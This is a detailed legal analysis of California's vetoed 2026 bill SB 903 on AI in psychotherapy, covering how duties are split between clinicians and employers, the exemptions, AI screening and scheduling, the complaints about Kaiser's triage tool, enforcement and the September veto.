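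The limits of "facilitates" are harder to define. A company that makes general video-call software helps therapy happen, much as a therapist's landlord does, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted to limit that company's use of AI. Other parts of the rule were also too broad if read literally. A hospital that provides psychotherapy could have used AI "only" for support in psychotherapy services, and so could not have used it to read mammograms. A licensing board would surely have applied the rule only to the hospital's psychotherapy work, and it could have narrowed "facilitates" in a similar way.

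### The employer's duties and the professional's

Clinicians often don't choose the software they work with, so subdivisions (c) and (d) of section 4989.84 divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. The subdivisions also applied to a "contracting entity," which would have included a platform that uses independent therapists.

From April 7 to July 2, responsibility depended mainly on who had chosen the tool. If the employer had not "selected, provided, directed, or mandated" it, the licensed professional had to ensure that its deployment complied with the bill and that its use was clinically appropriate. If the employer had "required or authorized" the tool, the employer was responsible for deploying it in compliance with the bill and for directing the professional to comply. The professional could then use the tool only in clinically appropriate ways.

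These two tests overlapped. If a therapist found a transcription app and the clinic's manager agreed to its use, both the therapist and the clinic were responsible for its deployment, because the clinic had authorized the app but had not selected or provided it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of the April text, did not reflect this overlap because it used "required or authorized" for both tests.

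Under the July 2 amendments, the professional's duty no longer depended on who chose the tool. Licensed professionals had to ensure that they and anyone they supervised used AI in a way that was clinically appropriate and complied with the bill. Employers kept their two duties for any tool they required or authorized. The Assembly privacy committee said the aim was to make people responsible for their own conduct and the conduct of those they supervise.

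This closed a gap in the earlier versions, which had not made supervisors responsible for their trainees' use of AI. But it also exposed employees to discipline for their employers' decisions. A therapist whose clinic required a tool that could not comply with the bill would have had to refuse to use it or risk a violation.

Padilla dealt with this problem in the last round of amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) dates to August 21. A new paragraph, (c)(2), protected a licensed professional from discipline or other enforcement under the bill if

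- the violation resulted "solely" from a feature, setting or other element of an AI tool;
- the professional could not control that element;
- the employer or contracting entity had "expressly or effectively required" the tool's use.

The word "solely" could have made the protection worthless, because a violation rarely occurs until someone uses the tool. The paragraph therefore added that the professional's required use of the tool would not count as a cause of the violation. It also expressly covered features that prevent a professional from using the tool lawfully.

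The protection covered only licensed professionals, so an unlicensed intake worker who had to use the same tool would not have had it, even though the bill's limits on AI applied to any individual. It also applied only to enforcement under SB 903, so a therapist could still have faced a malpractice suit or a case under privacy law.

The paragraph also did not protect a therapist from being fired for refusing to use a tool. Another 2026 bill, AB 2575, would have protected health care workers' professional judgment from restrictions or retaliation by employers, according to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' description of it in May.

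### A note-taking tool that labels emotions

Suppose a clinic requires its therapists to use an AI tool that transcribes sessions and labels the client's emotions with words such as "angry" or "hopeless." The therapists cannot switch off the labeling, and the tool adds the labels to the client's record without the review and approval that SB 903 would have required for detecting emotions.

The clinic would have answered for this violation because it required the tool and was therefore responsible for deploying it in compliance with the bill. It had also allowed AI to detect emotions without approval, which section 4989.84(b) separately prohibited. A memo telling therapists to follow the law would have met the clinic's duty to direct them, but not its duty to deploy a compliant tool.

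The therapist would have had a strong claim to protection under (c)(2), because the labels came from a feature outside the therapist's control. The same would have been true if a client refused to be recorded but the clinic's mandatory tool recorded every session anyway. But a therapist who could have asked for consent and forgot would have been responsible for the omission.

A small change in the software could have shifted some of the responsibility to the therapist. If the tool had held each label in a draft until the therapist accepted or deleted it, the therapist could have complied by reviewing the draft. Filing the draft unread would have been the therapist's own failure, so the violation would not have resulted "solely" from the tool. A heavy caseload might explain the failure, but (c)(2) covered elements of an AI tool and did not mention working conditions.

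If the clinic offered the original tool as an option and the therapist chose to use it, both could have been in violation. The therapist would have lost the protection because nobody required them to use the tool, and the clinic would still have been responsible for deployment because it had authorized the tool.

The bill included tools that an employer "effectively" required, presumably because a tool can be optional in name only. If a clinic allowed three minutes for each note and only the AI tool could produce one that quickly, the therapist would have had a good argument that the clinic effectively required it. The argument would have been weak if the clinic had merely praised the tool at staff meetings. The bill gave no test for the cases in between.

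If a therapist secretly installed an AI tool, the clinic would have had no duty under subdivision (d), because it had neither required nor authorized the tool. The therapist would have been responsible. The clinic might still have violated section 4989.84(b) if a manager discovered the tool and let the therapist keep using it, because that would arguably have been allowing it.

A therapist in private practice who bought the same tool would have had no protection either, even though the software company had locked the setting. Subdivisions (c) and (d) assigned no responsibility to software companies as such. To act against the company, a board would have needed to show that the company itself "allowed" the emotion detection, or that selling the tool amounted to facilitating psychotherapy.

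## Exemptions and the changes of August 2026

Under Section 4989.87 of the enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, none of these duties would have applied to religious counseling, peer support, public self-help materials, AI used solely for training or simulation, or certain research.

The January version of the bill exempted only religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials. Padilla added exemptions for training and simulation on April 7 and for research on June 8, according to the versions posted on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. The wider exemption for FDA-cleared tools was in the bill only from June 8 to July 2.

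The August 21 amendments did not change this list, but they added three uses of AI to section 4989.84 that would not have needed a professional's prior approval.

### Religious counseling and peer support

The bill defined religious counseling as counseling by clergy members, pastoral counselors or other religious leaders within the scope of their religious duties. The services had to be "explicitly faith based," and nobody could present them as psychotherapy or clinical mental health services. A minister who used AI to write up conversations with grieving parishioners would have been exempt unless the minister advertised the counseling as "Christian psychotherapy."

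The exemption for religious counseling and peer support probably mattered most for recording. The definition of psychotherapy services already excluded both, but the consent rule also covered "psychotherapeutic communications," and the definition of that term has no such exclusion. Without the exemption, a pastor who let AI transcribe a conversation about someone's drinking might have needed documented consent.

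The exemption would not quite have covered a chatbot that counsels believers from scripture, because a chatbot is not a religious leader. A church could have argued that its pastor was providing the counseling through the chatbot, but the argument would have been weak if the pastor never read the conversations. Even without the exemption, the bill would have restricted the chatbot only if it diagnosed or treated a disorder, or if the church advertised it as therapy.

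The California Board of Behavioral Sciences suggested a narrower definition, which it was pursuing in another 2026 bill, AB 1598. That bill would exempt religious officials from the Board's licensing laws only if they worked under the direct auspices of an established faith-based entity, charged no separate fee, and did not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A pastor who charges $80 an hour for faith-based marriage counseling would not qualify under this definition but could have qualified under SB 903's. The Board accepted that the definitions might reasonably differ because SB 903 involved several licensing boards, and Padilla kept the original wording.

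Peer support meant services in which people with lived experience of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use disorders offered encouragement, understanding and guidance "without clinical intervention." A volunteer in recovery could have used AI to draft weekly messages to a support group. A peer worker who used AI to decide whether a group member needed hospital care would have lost the exemption, because that is a clinical judgment. A company could not have used the exemption by marketing its chatbot as a "peer," because software has no lived experience.

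### Self-help materials

Self-help materials and educational resources were exempt if they were available to the public and did not purport to offer psychotherapy services. A free website about sleep and low mood would have qualified, but not an app that promised to treat depression or one that a clinic gave only to its own patients.

In its August summary, the Medical Board of California described these as materials that "do not offer psychotherapy services," but the bill's wording was "do not purport to offer." Under the bill's wording, a company might have led users through a full course of treatment for depression, called it "mood exercises," and claimed exemption from the whole bill, including the rule on review by a licensed professional.

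A licensing board could have replied that a company purports to offer treatment by visibly providing it, or that an interactive program is not "material" or a "resource". Those words fit a workbook or a video better than a chatbot, but the bill did not define them.

### Skill-building apps alongside therapy

The self-help exemption was also relevant to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' request that Padilla consider expressly allowing supervised apps that teach therapy skills. The Board raised this as a technical point, not an essential amendment. It said the apps reinforce what a client has learned in therapy and make no independent therapeutic decisions.

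The Board's staff thought only the self-help exemption might cover the apps. In August, they advised the Board to review the bill's two core definitions before deciding whether it still had concerns. The August 21 amendments did not mention the apps, so the question was still open when the bill reached the governor.

Whether the bill covered an app would have depended on the app. An app that shows everyone the same fixed lessons may not be AI under the bill's definition, but one that adapts to the user is harder to classify. If a therapist recommended an app that anyone could download, the exemption arguably still applied, just as a therapist's recommendation doesn't change the status of a self-help book. But a board could have replied that the therapist was using the app to treat a disorder, and that the bill regulated this use even if the app itself was exempt.

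If the company sold the app only through therapists, the exemption would not have applied, because the public could not get it. The app's therapeutic messages would then have needed either FDA clearance and HIPAA compliance or a licensed professional's review and approval. This is odd, because the Board had wanted supervision to make an app easier to use, yet the app with the most professional supervision would have faced the strictest rules.

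### Training, simulation and research

The exemption for training and simulation would have covered a chatbot that plays a suicidal patient so that students can practice their responses. The AI had to be used "solely" for such purposes, so the exemption would have narrowly excluded a tool that transcribed a trainee's sessions with real patients, graded the trainee's technique and also drafted the progress notes.

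Without the notes, the same tool might have been exempt even from the rule on consent to transcription, which lawmakers probably did not intend. Other privacy laws on recording could still have applied.

The word "simulation" beside "training" suggests that lawmakers had human students in mind. A software company could have argued that "training" also covered AI models, so a system it was still training on session transcripts was exempt. That reading is weak, because it would have defeated much of the bill's rule against unlawfully training models on therapy data.

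The research exemption was narrower. It used the federal health privacy rules' definition of research, a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. It covered only studies conducted by an academic or nonprofit research institution that followed the applicable federal or international rules on privacy, ethics and the protection of human subjects.

A university could therefore have tested an uncleared therapy chatbot without a professional approving what the chatbot told participants. A company that ran the same trial with its own staff, under the same ethical rules, would not have been exempt. This could have been an obstacle for companies seeking FDA clearance. They need evidence about their product, but SB 903 would have required a professional to review the product's therapeutic conversations until it was cleared. A company could have paid a university to conduct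 the trial. It could also have had clinicians review the conversations, but then it would have been testing a supervised chatbot instead of the product it hoped to sell.

The exemption probably wouldn't have covered a clinic's internal check of whether AI saves its therapists time either, since such a check is meant to improve one clinic rather than add to general knowledge.

### Three uses without prior approval

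The August 21 text adds subdivision (e) to section 4989.84, and the enrolled text keeps it. The July 2 text, which the Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its August analysis, ends the section at subdivision (d). According to LegiScan, the Assembly made the August amendments on the floor, eight days after the bill left its last committee. Analyses and news reports from earlier in August therefore do not reflect them.

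Under subdivision (e), nothing in the bill would have prohibited AI from doing the following, or required a licensed professional's prior review and approval:

- recommending that people who express serious mental health concerns discuss their need for psychotherapy with a licensed professional;
- giving a standardized screening questionnaire, scoring it by the questionnaire's own rules, and sending the answers and score to a licensed professional;
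- scheduling, confirming or canceling appointments, sending reminders, and explaining how to prepare for a visit.

Each exempt use had limits. The bill's ordinary rules would have applied to anything beyond those limits, so the AI might still have been allowed to act with a professional's approval.

The recommendation had to respond to an "articulated expression" of concern. A clinic's intake chatbot could have responded to a patient who typed "I can't go on like this," but not to a tremble in the patient's voice. It also could not have relied on subdivision (e) to tell the patient to see a psychiatrist within two days, because that would have meant judging how urgent the patient's need was.

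Read literally, the provision did not cover referring someone to a crisis line, although SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A board would have been very unlikely to punish a clinic for such a referral, but lawmakers could easily have listed it.

Administrative support already included appointments and reminders, but it had to assist a licensed professional. The new scheduling provision had no such condition, so it would have helped an addiction clinic whose certified drug counselors were not on the bill's list of licensed professionals. Scheduling could not involve triage. A chatbot could have offered the earliest appointment to the first caller, but it could not have prioritized callers by the severity of their symptoms.

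### A depression questionnaire scored by AI

The PHQ-9 is a common nine-question survey about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Patients score from 0 to 3 on each question, for a total of up to 27. The usual cut points are 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe, according to a complaint about Kaiser Permanente by the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026).

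Suppose a clinic's AI gives the PHQ-9 to a new patient, who scores 14:

| What the AI does | Allowed without prior approval under subdivision (e)? |
|---|---|
| Asks the nine questions and collects the answers | Yes |
| Adds up the score | Yes |
| Sends the answers and the score to a psychologist | Yes |
| Tells the patient that 14 suggests moderate depression | No |
| Moves the patient ahead of someone who scored 8 | No |
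| Recommends virtual therapy because the score is below 15 | No |
| Offers the patient the next free appointment, whatever the score | Yes, as scheduling |

It is less clear whether the AI could have labeled the score "moderate" when sending it to the psychologist. The clinic could have argued that the cut points are part of the standard scoring rules, but the label is also an evaluation of the patient's condition. Sending only the number would have been safer, and a psychologist would know what it meant.

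The ninth question would have created a more serious problem because it asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If a patient had answered "nearly every day" on a Friday night, subdivision (e) would have let the AI forward the answer but not use it to mark the case as urgent. An automatic alert would have counted as triage, though a clinician's response might have served as the required review. A clinic could have avoided the problem by showing every patient a crisis number and having someone on duty read every result immediately, but a small practice might not have had the staff.

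The wording resembles an existing state law on telephone triage by health plans, which the union's complaint quotes. That law lets unlicensed staff ask patients questions on behalf of licensed staff but forbids them to use the answers to "assess, evaluate, advise, or make a decision" about a patient's condition. SB 903 used almost the same verbs and added "inform." It would have treated AI much like these unlicensed staff, who may pass on the answers but not interpret them.

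The patient would probably not have needed to consent to an online questionnaire, because the bill required consent only for recording or transcribing triage or screening. The bill's official digest describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition for using AI to "triage or screen" someone, and Route Fifty described it similarly. It is less clear whether a spoken questionnaire that AI transcribed would have required consent.

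### The hospitals' objection

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected to the June text's limits on AI screening and scheduling tools. In their letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that these tools support a licensed provider's judgment rather than replace it, and they wanted the bill to reflect that distinction.

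Both associations remained opposed after the July change that allowed AI triage with approval. The Medical Board's analysis for its August 20 meeting repeated the objection and listed them as opposed unless Padilla amended the bill.

The next day's amendments dealt with both kinds of tool the associations had named, so they look like a response to the letter. But they gave the associations only part of what they wanted. The associations had defended tools that direct patients to the right care, and a tool that merely passes on a score does not do that. A hospital could have automated the questionnaire, but a clinician would still have had to review each decision about what care the patient needed.

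The associations' concern about delay was reasonable. A patient who scores 2 on the PHQ-9 and mainly wants a class on managing stress may not need a clinician to approve that suggestion. But a low score can be wrong. In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist on the union's bargaining committee, noted that people with depression often understate their symptoms.

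### The complaints about Kaiser Permanente

The union was already challenging Kaiser's triage before SB 903 existed. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) reported that the union complained to the state in April 2025 about clerical staff and an algorithm triaging patients in Southern California. That July, NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (2025) made a similar allegation about Northern California, describing unlicensed telephone staff who read scripted questions and relied on an algorithm to determine when patients should see a therapist.

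The complaint of July 20, 2026 concerns E-Visit, Kaiser's online screening tool. According to the union, licensed clinicians in Northern California used to spend 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient, taking a brief history and checking for risk of self-harm. E-Visit instead asks up to 15 multiple-choice questions, eight from the PHQ-9 and seven from the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire on anxiety.

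The union's main evidence is a set of screenshots from four E-Visits between April 23 and June 8, 2026:

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting a local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
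| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

The depression score stops at 24 because Kaiser leaves out the PHQ-9 question about self-harm. E-Visit's opening page tells people with thoughts of self-harm to call their local clinic instead. The union argues that Kaiser therefore fails to screen for suicide risk. It also objects that the patient with the highest possible scores received no guidance on how soon they should be seen.

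The screenshots are good evidence that the recommendations depend on the scores and appear within seconds. They cannot show whether a clinician reads the answers later, and four cases are too few to reveal how the tool works. It could be using a simple table of score cutoffs, which may not have counted as AI under SB 903.

Kaiser disputes the union's account. Its spokesperson, Lena Howland, told CalMatters that clinical decisions remain with licensed professionals and that the tool does not use AI to determine medical necessity. Howland also said that patients can seek care by phone instead of online, using a number displayed during the E-Visit. But Kaiser gave no details of the technology and did not attend a July hearing on the matter in San Francisco.

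In a December 2025 blog post, Kaiser said that a health care professional reviews patients' answers and that patients receive a reply within four hours. The union considers the instant recommendations proof that this is untrue. But the post describes E-Visits for about 30 health concerns, so it may not accurately describe the mental health version. A clinician might also review the answers after the recommendation appears, though by then the patient could already have booked the wrong kind of care.

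The union has an interest in the outcome because its members would do much of the triage if Kaiser returned the work to licensed clinicians. By July 2026 it had also been negotiating a contract with Kaiser for more than a year. The state's Department of Managed Health Care, which oversees health plans, confirmed that it was investigating but kept details confidential.

The complaint rests on an existing state law that bars health plans from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" replace a provider's decision when they review whether care is medically necessary. The law covers simple algorithms as well as AI, so in that respect it is broader than SB 903. But it applies only to these reviews, and Kaiser denies that E-Visit determines medical necessity.

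If E-Visit had counted as AI under SB 903, subdivision (e) would not have protected it, because it uses patients' scores to recommend particular kinds of care. The missing question also makes it doubtful that Kaiser's questionnaire was "standardized." Kaiser could have kept the online form by restoring that question and having a licensed professional read the score and choose the care. Patients would have waited longer than a few seconds, but perhaps no longer than the four hours Kaiser mentioned in its blog post.

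## How the bill would have been enforced

A patient who thought that a tool like Kaiser's broke SB 903 would have had to complain to a regulator, because the bill created no express right to sue. Section 4989.86 of the enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, set out who would have enforced the bill:

- The "appropriate" licensing board or enforcement agency had authority over violations.
- The appropriate board could ask a court for an injunction or restraining order under section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code.
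- Boards and enforcement agencies kept any other remedy that the law already gave them.
- Boards could write the regulations needed to implement the bill.
- If jurisdiction was unclear, the Director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, or the Director's designee, would choose the board or agency.

The first four provisions date from April 7. Padilla added the last one on August 21.

The bill refers briefly to the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 125.5* (2023). Under that section, one of the department's boards can, with the Director's prior approval, petition a superior court to restrain "any person" who has violated, or is about to violate, a law the board enforces. The court can also order that person to pay restitution to anyone the violation injured and to repay the board's investigation expenses.

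Restitution would probably have been available under SB 903, because the bill preserved the boards' other remedies. A company might have argued otherwise, since the bill mentioned only injunctions and restraining orders.

The bill did not define "enforcement agency." The phrase may have been meant for people such as school psychologists, who hold a state credential instead of a board license. It might also have included the Attorney General, but the bill expressly gave the power to seek injunctions only to boards. Under the state's marriage and family therapist act, the Attorney General or a district attorney can also seek an injunction, according to Legalfina's summary of section 4983.1.

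The Attorney General might also have been able to act under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The 2025 legal advisory quoted by the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions said that using AI to make decisions about patients' treatment may be an "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice under that law.

### No fixed fine and no express right to sue

In April, Padilla removed the January version's $10,000 fine, and no later version set a fine of its own.

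Under SB 903, a company that advertised its chatbot as therapy for a year and stopped when a board objected might have paid nothing for a first violation. A court could have ordered restitution, but only if the board went to court and showed that the violation had injured someone. The boards could have tried to create a fine by regulation, but companies would have objected that lawmakers had deliberately removed one from the bill.

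The bill also gave patients no express right to sue, whereas SB 243 lets injured users of companion chatbots do so. A patient could still have sued a therapist for malpractice and might have cited a violation of SB 903 as evidence of careless treatment.

### Whether a violation would have been a crime

The bill's provisions set no criminal penalty, but the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, describes the bill in its digest as "expanding the scope of existing crimes."

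California must reimburse local governments for certain costs that state laws impose on them. Under the bill's final section, no reimbursement is due because the only such costs would come from creating or changing a crime. Neither that section nor the digest specifies which crime the bill would have expanded, but the most likely candidates are the two sets of existing crimes that the digest describes.

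The first set is in the licensing acts that the Board of Behavioral Sciences enforces. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *California § 4983* (2026), violating the marriage and family therapist act is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. The code's *Section 4999.86* (2021) sets the same penalty for violating the clinical counselor act.

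SB 903 would have been Chapter 13.6, separate from the therapist act, which is Chapter 13. On a literal reading, a therapist who forgot to ask for consent would have violated SB 903 but not the therapist act, and so committed no crime under section 4983. A prosecutor could have argued that violating SB 903 was unprofessional conduct and therefore also violated the therapist act. But the section on unprofessional conduct sets out grounds for losing a license rather than making the conduct a crime.

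The second set is in the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. According to the digest, violating the act's rules on releasing patient information is a misdemeanor if it causes a patient economic loss or personal injury. SB 903 would have required any use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the act. Therapists generally have to do so already, so this would have changed little for them.

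If SB 903 extended the act to software companies it did not already cover, one that released therapy transcripts and caused a patient to lose a job could have faced a new criminal charge. The Medical Board of California notes that the act already restricts some businesses that offer software to consumers, so the change would probably have affected mainly companies that sell only to clinics.

An unlicensed company that advertised a chatbot as therapy would probably not have committed a crime under SB 903 alone. But if its service amounted to practicing medicine or family therapy without a license, the company would already have been committing a crime under existing law.

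### What the boards could already do

Because SB 903 preserved other remedies, much of its practical force would have come from powers the boards already had:

| Existing power | Who it applies to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| License discipline | Licensees | Suspend or revoke a license |
| Temporary restraining order (section 125.7) | Health care licensees | Restrain a licensee through a court |
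| Citation by the Board of Behavioral Sciences | Unlicensed practitioners | Order them to stop and fine them up to $5,000 |
| Advertising citation (section 149) | People advertising professional services without a license | Order them to stop and to disconnect the advertised telephone number |
| Injunction (section 125.5) | Any person | Restrain violations, with possible restitution and repayment of investigation expenses |
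| Action under AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI that implies it is licensed | Restrain the use of protected titles and similar claims |

Unlicensed practice is also an infraction punishable by a fine, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The board's citations are separate from any criminal or civil case, so an unlicensed practitioner could face a citation as well as a court case.

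As the board describes it, the $5,000 citation is for unlicensed practice, so it would not have applied automatically to every violation of SB 903. An unlicensed company would have violated the bill by calling its chatbot a therapist, but to issue this citation the board would still have needed to show that the company was practicing a licensed profession.

### A complaint against a therapist

Suppose a marriage and family therapist in private practice uses an AI tool to transcribe a session without asking the client. The client finds out a week later, when the therapist mentions the transcript.

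The client could have filed a complaint through BreEZe, an online system that many of the department's programs use, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses family therapists, so it clearly should have been the one to investigate.

The investigator would probably have checked the client's record first. SB 903 defined consent as an agreement "documented in the record," so a missing entry would have been strong evidence of a violation even if the therapist insisted the client had agreed aloud. The bill's protection for employees would not have helped the therapist, because no employer required the tool.

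The board could then have considered discipline. *Section 4982* (2025) of the California Business and Professions Code allows it to suspend or revoke a therapist's license for unprofessional conduct, including conduct not listed in the section. Unlike Nevada's law, SB 903 did not expressly call violations unprofessional conduct. But it protected some employees from "discipline or any other enforcement action under this chapter," which implies that other licensed professionals could have been disciplined. In May, the Medical Board of California likewise read the bill as giving each board authority over violations by its own licensees.

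Revoking a license over one transcript would seem excessive, but if the therapist kept transcribing sessions without consent, the board could have asked a court for a temporary restraining order. *Section 125.7* (2022) of the California Business and Professions Code allows such an order against a health care licensee if the board supports its petition with sworn statements and legal arguments.

The client who complained might have received nothing, because discipline protects future clients but does not provide compensation. Restitution would have required a petition under section 125.5 and proof of an injury, which could be hard to show if the transcript never left the therapist's computer.

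### The AI complaints the board had already received

The Board of Behavioral Sciences gave three examples of its recent AI complaints. All three concerned therapists, and SB 903 would have affected each one differently.

SB 903 might not have helped the client whose therapist allegedly wrote notes with AI against the client's wishes, because its consent rule covered only recording and transcription. Privacy law probably already covered the therapist who accidentally pasted a client's details into an AI tool, so the bill would mainly have given the board another basis for acting.

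SB 903 might have made the most difference to the third complaint, about a therapist who used AI to guide a session. If the tool transcribed the conversation, the therapist would have needed the client's consent. Its suggestions about what to say next could also have been therapeutic recommendations, which the bill required a licensed professional to review and approve. The therapist could have replied that choosing to use a suggestion counted as approval. The board would then have had to decide whether glancing at a screen during a session counted as review.

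### A complaint against a chatbot company

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for $20 a month with the slogan "therapy whenever you need it." The company employs no clinicians, and its advertising does not mention psychologists, counselors or licenses. A user with depression subscribes for six months, gets worse, and wants to complain.

The advertisement would very likely have violated SB 903 because it claims the chatbot provides therapy. But the user might not have known where to send the complaint, because several boards license people who provide psychotherapy.

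In May, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences said it was unclear which board should act if a chatbot offered restricted services without identifying them as family therapy, counseling or another profession's work. The responsibility could have fallen to the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Registered Nursing or the Board of Behavioral Sciences itself. In August, the board's staff reported that the concern "has not been addressed."

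AB 489 also leaves enforcement to the appropriate board, but its rules often make that board easier to identify. If a chatbot calls itself a psychologist, the complaint naturally goes to the Board of Psychology. SB 903 would also have covered companies that avoided protected titles, and in those cases there would have been no title to identify the board.

Under the August 21 amendment, the Director of Consumer Affairs would have chosen which board handled a complaint. The Director could have sent a complaint to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, for example, or asked a designee to make all such decisions. This would have reduced the risk that each board would leave the case to another.

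The amendment set no deadline and gave no criteria for the choice. The choice could have affected the outcome, because each appropriate board could write its own regulations. If the Board of Psychology had adopted a stricter definition of "review and approval" than the Board of Behavioral Sciences, a company's obligations might have depended on which board received the case. The boards could have avoided this by agreeing on common rules, but the bill did not require them to.

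Once it had the case, the board might have proved the violation with screenshots of the advertisement and a short test of the chatbot. Because there was no license to revoke, the board's main remedy would have been a court order under section 125.5, for which it would have needed the Director's approval.

The court could have ordered the company to stop calling the product therapy. It could also have ordered restitution, perhaps including the $120 the user paid, if the board proved that the violation had injured the user. The company could have kept selling the chatbot under a different slogan, unless the board also proved that it was breaking other rules, such as the requirement that a professional approve AI's therapeutic conversations.

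The board might have combined this case with claims under older laws. If it could prove unlicensed practice, it could have issued a citation of up to $5,000. If the company had falsely claimed that clinical evidence supported its chatbot, it might also have broken the state's rules on misleading advertising.

### Whether the amendment settled who could act against employers

In May and August, the Board of Behavioral Sciences said it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers. SB 903 would have made a clinic responsible for the AI tools it required or authorized, but the boards mostly license people. A clinic might employ a psychologist, a family therapist and a psychiatric nurse, each of whom answers to a different board.

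The August amendment did not name a board for cases against employers, but it let the Director choose one. If the clinic had required all three clinicians to use a tool that detected emotions without approval, the Director could have assigned the clinic's case to any of the three boards. That board could then have sought an injunction, because section 125.5 applies to "any person", not only the board's own licensees.

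It is less certain that the Director could have assigned a case to an agency outside the Department of Consumer Affairs, such as the Department of Managed Health Care, which was already investigating Kaiser's screening tool. The bill let the Director choose an "enforcement agency" but did not specify whether this included agencies the Director does not supervise.

The amendment also gave the chosen board no new penalty for employers. A board could have disciplined a therapist but could not have suspended a clinic's license that another agency had issued. This limit mattered more after August 21, because the same amendments protected employees from discipline for some faults in tools their employers required. In those cases, the employer might have been the only one who could be held responsible for the violation, and the board would probably have had to take the employer to court.

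### What enforcement would have cost

The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected SB 903 to increase complaints about its licensees by 5%, or about 150 a year, because therapists increasingly rely on AI. It asked for one permanent half-time analyst to handle the added complaints. That analyst would work roughly 1,000 hours a year, or about seven hours per added complaint.

The estimate is quite uncertain. The board had received only "a few" AI complaints in the previous year, so 150 would have been a very large increase. A new law might have led more clients to complain, but the board did not explain how it arrived at 5%. It gave the same figure in May and August, although Padilla had rewritten much of the bill in between.

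The figure also left out the cases that were hardest to assign, which were complaints about employers and those with unclear jurisdiction. The board expected these to add work but said it could not fully estimate their number or cost. The August 21 amendment, made after this analysis, might have made the workload easier to predict once the Director had assigned a few cases.

The Medical Board expected only "minor and absorbable" costs for enforcement and communication, perhaps because psychiatrists are a small share of the physicians it licenses. But it warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction. Section 125.5 lets a court make the losing side repay the board's investigation expenses, but does not mention its legal fees. A board with a limited budget might therefore have hesitated to sue a large technology company, even with a strong case.

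In its analysis for a May 4 hearing, the Senate Committee on Appropriations called the cost to the boards "unknown, potentially significant," depending on the number of complaints, and said the boards might also face one-time costs for writing regulations.

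## Passage, veto and the law now in force

Despite uncertainty about enforcement costs, the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill on August 13 by 13 votes to 0, according to LegiScan. The full Assembly passed it on August 30 by 74 votes to 1, with four members absent, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 40 votes to 0.

*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. Both counts total 75, so three members may have switched from no to yes after the release went out. The Assembly lets members change their votes later the same day if the outcome doesn't change.

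The most divided vote came on August 21, the day of the last amendments, when the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its own rules. At least 16 of the 17 members who opposed the suspension did not vote against the bill itself nine days later.

### The opponents' case and the supporters' answer

A July analysis by the California State Assembly listed TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association among the opponents. Teladoc and ATA Action had objected on behalf of the telehealth industry in the spring. Most of these groups' arguments were about AI that works alongside clinicians, rather than chatbots sold as replacements for them.

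Opponents generally complained that the bill made too little allowance for differences in risk. A licensed professional would have had to approve an AI suggestion that a mildly stressed patient try a class, just as they would a diagnosis of psychosis. In a state short of clinicians, each approval would have taken time that could have been spent treating patients. The opponents also argued that licensing and privacy laws already covered much of what the bill did. If they were right, the new rules would have fallen mostly on providers who already obeyed the law.

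Supporters drew a different conclusion from the shortage. Padilla's office said people turn to chatbots because of it and therefore need protection. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association said the bill balanced consumer protection with wider access to tools that help trained professionals. Her argument has some merit, since the bill let AI handle billing and draft notes without approval, and psychologists who use AI for administrative work report saving several hours a week. But it doesn't answer the objection about screening, where the approval itself takes the time.

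Joy Alafia, who heads the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, warned that AI can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes, or validate clients when they need guidance. These dangers arise mainly when a chatbot acts alone, and most of the opponents were not defending that use.

The press release also cited an American Psychiatric Association survey in which 80% of members were at least moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. This finding supports caution about AI in therapy, but it also complicates the case for the bill, because professionals' approval of AI's output is a weaker safeguard if they are poorly trained to judge it.

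It is unclear whether the August 21 amendments led any opponent to drop its opposition. The two health associations and TechNet stated their objections before the amendments, which only partly addressed their concerns about screening.

### The veto of September 30

The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 30, the last day he could act. If he had done nothing, it would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains.

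Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarizes the veto message. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations. He was also concerned that the definition of psychotherapy services would cover general-purpose AI. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

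The objection about routine screening fits the enrolled text fairly well. AI could have scored a standard depression questionnaire without approval, but it could not have told a patient with a very low score that a stress management class would be enough. The bill had no quicker procedure for low-risk results, even when a patient had denied thoughts of self-harm.

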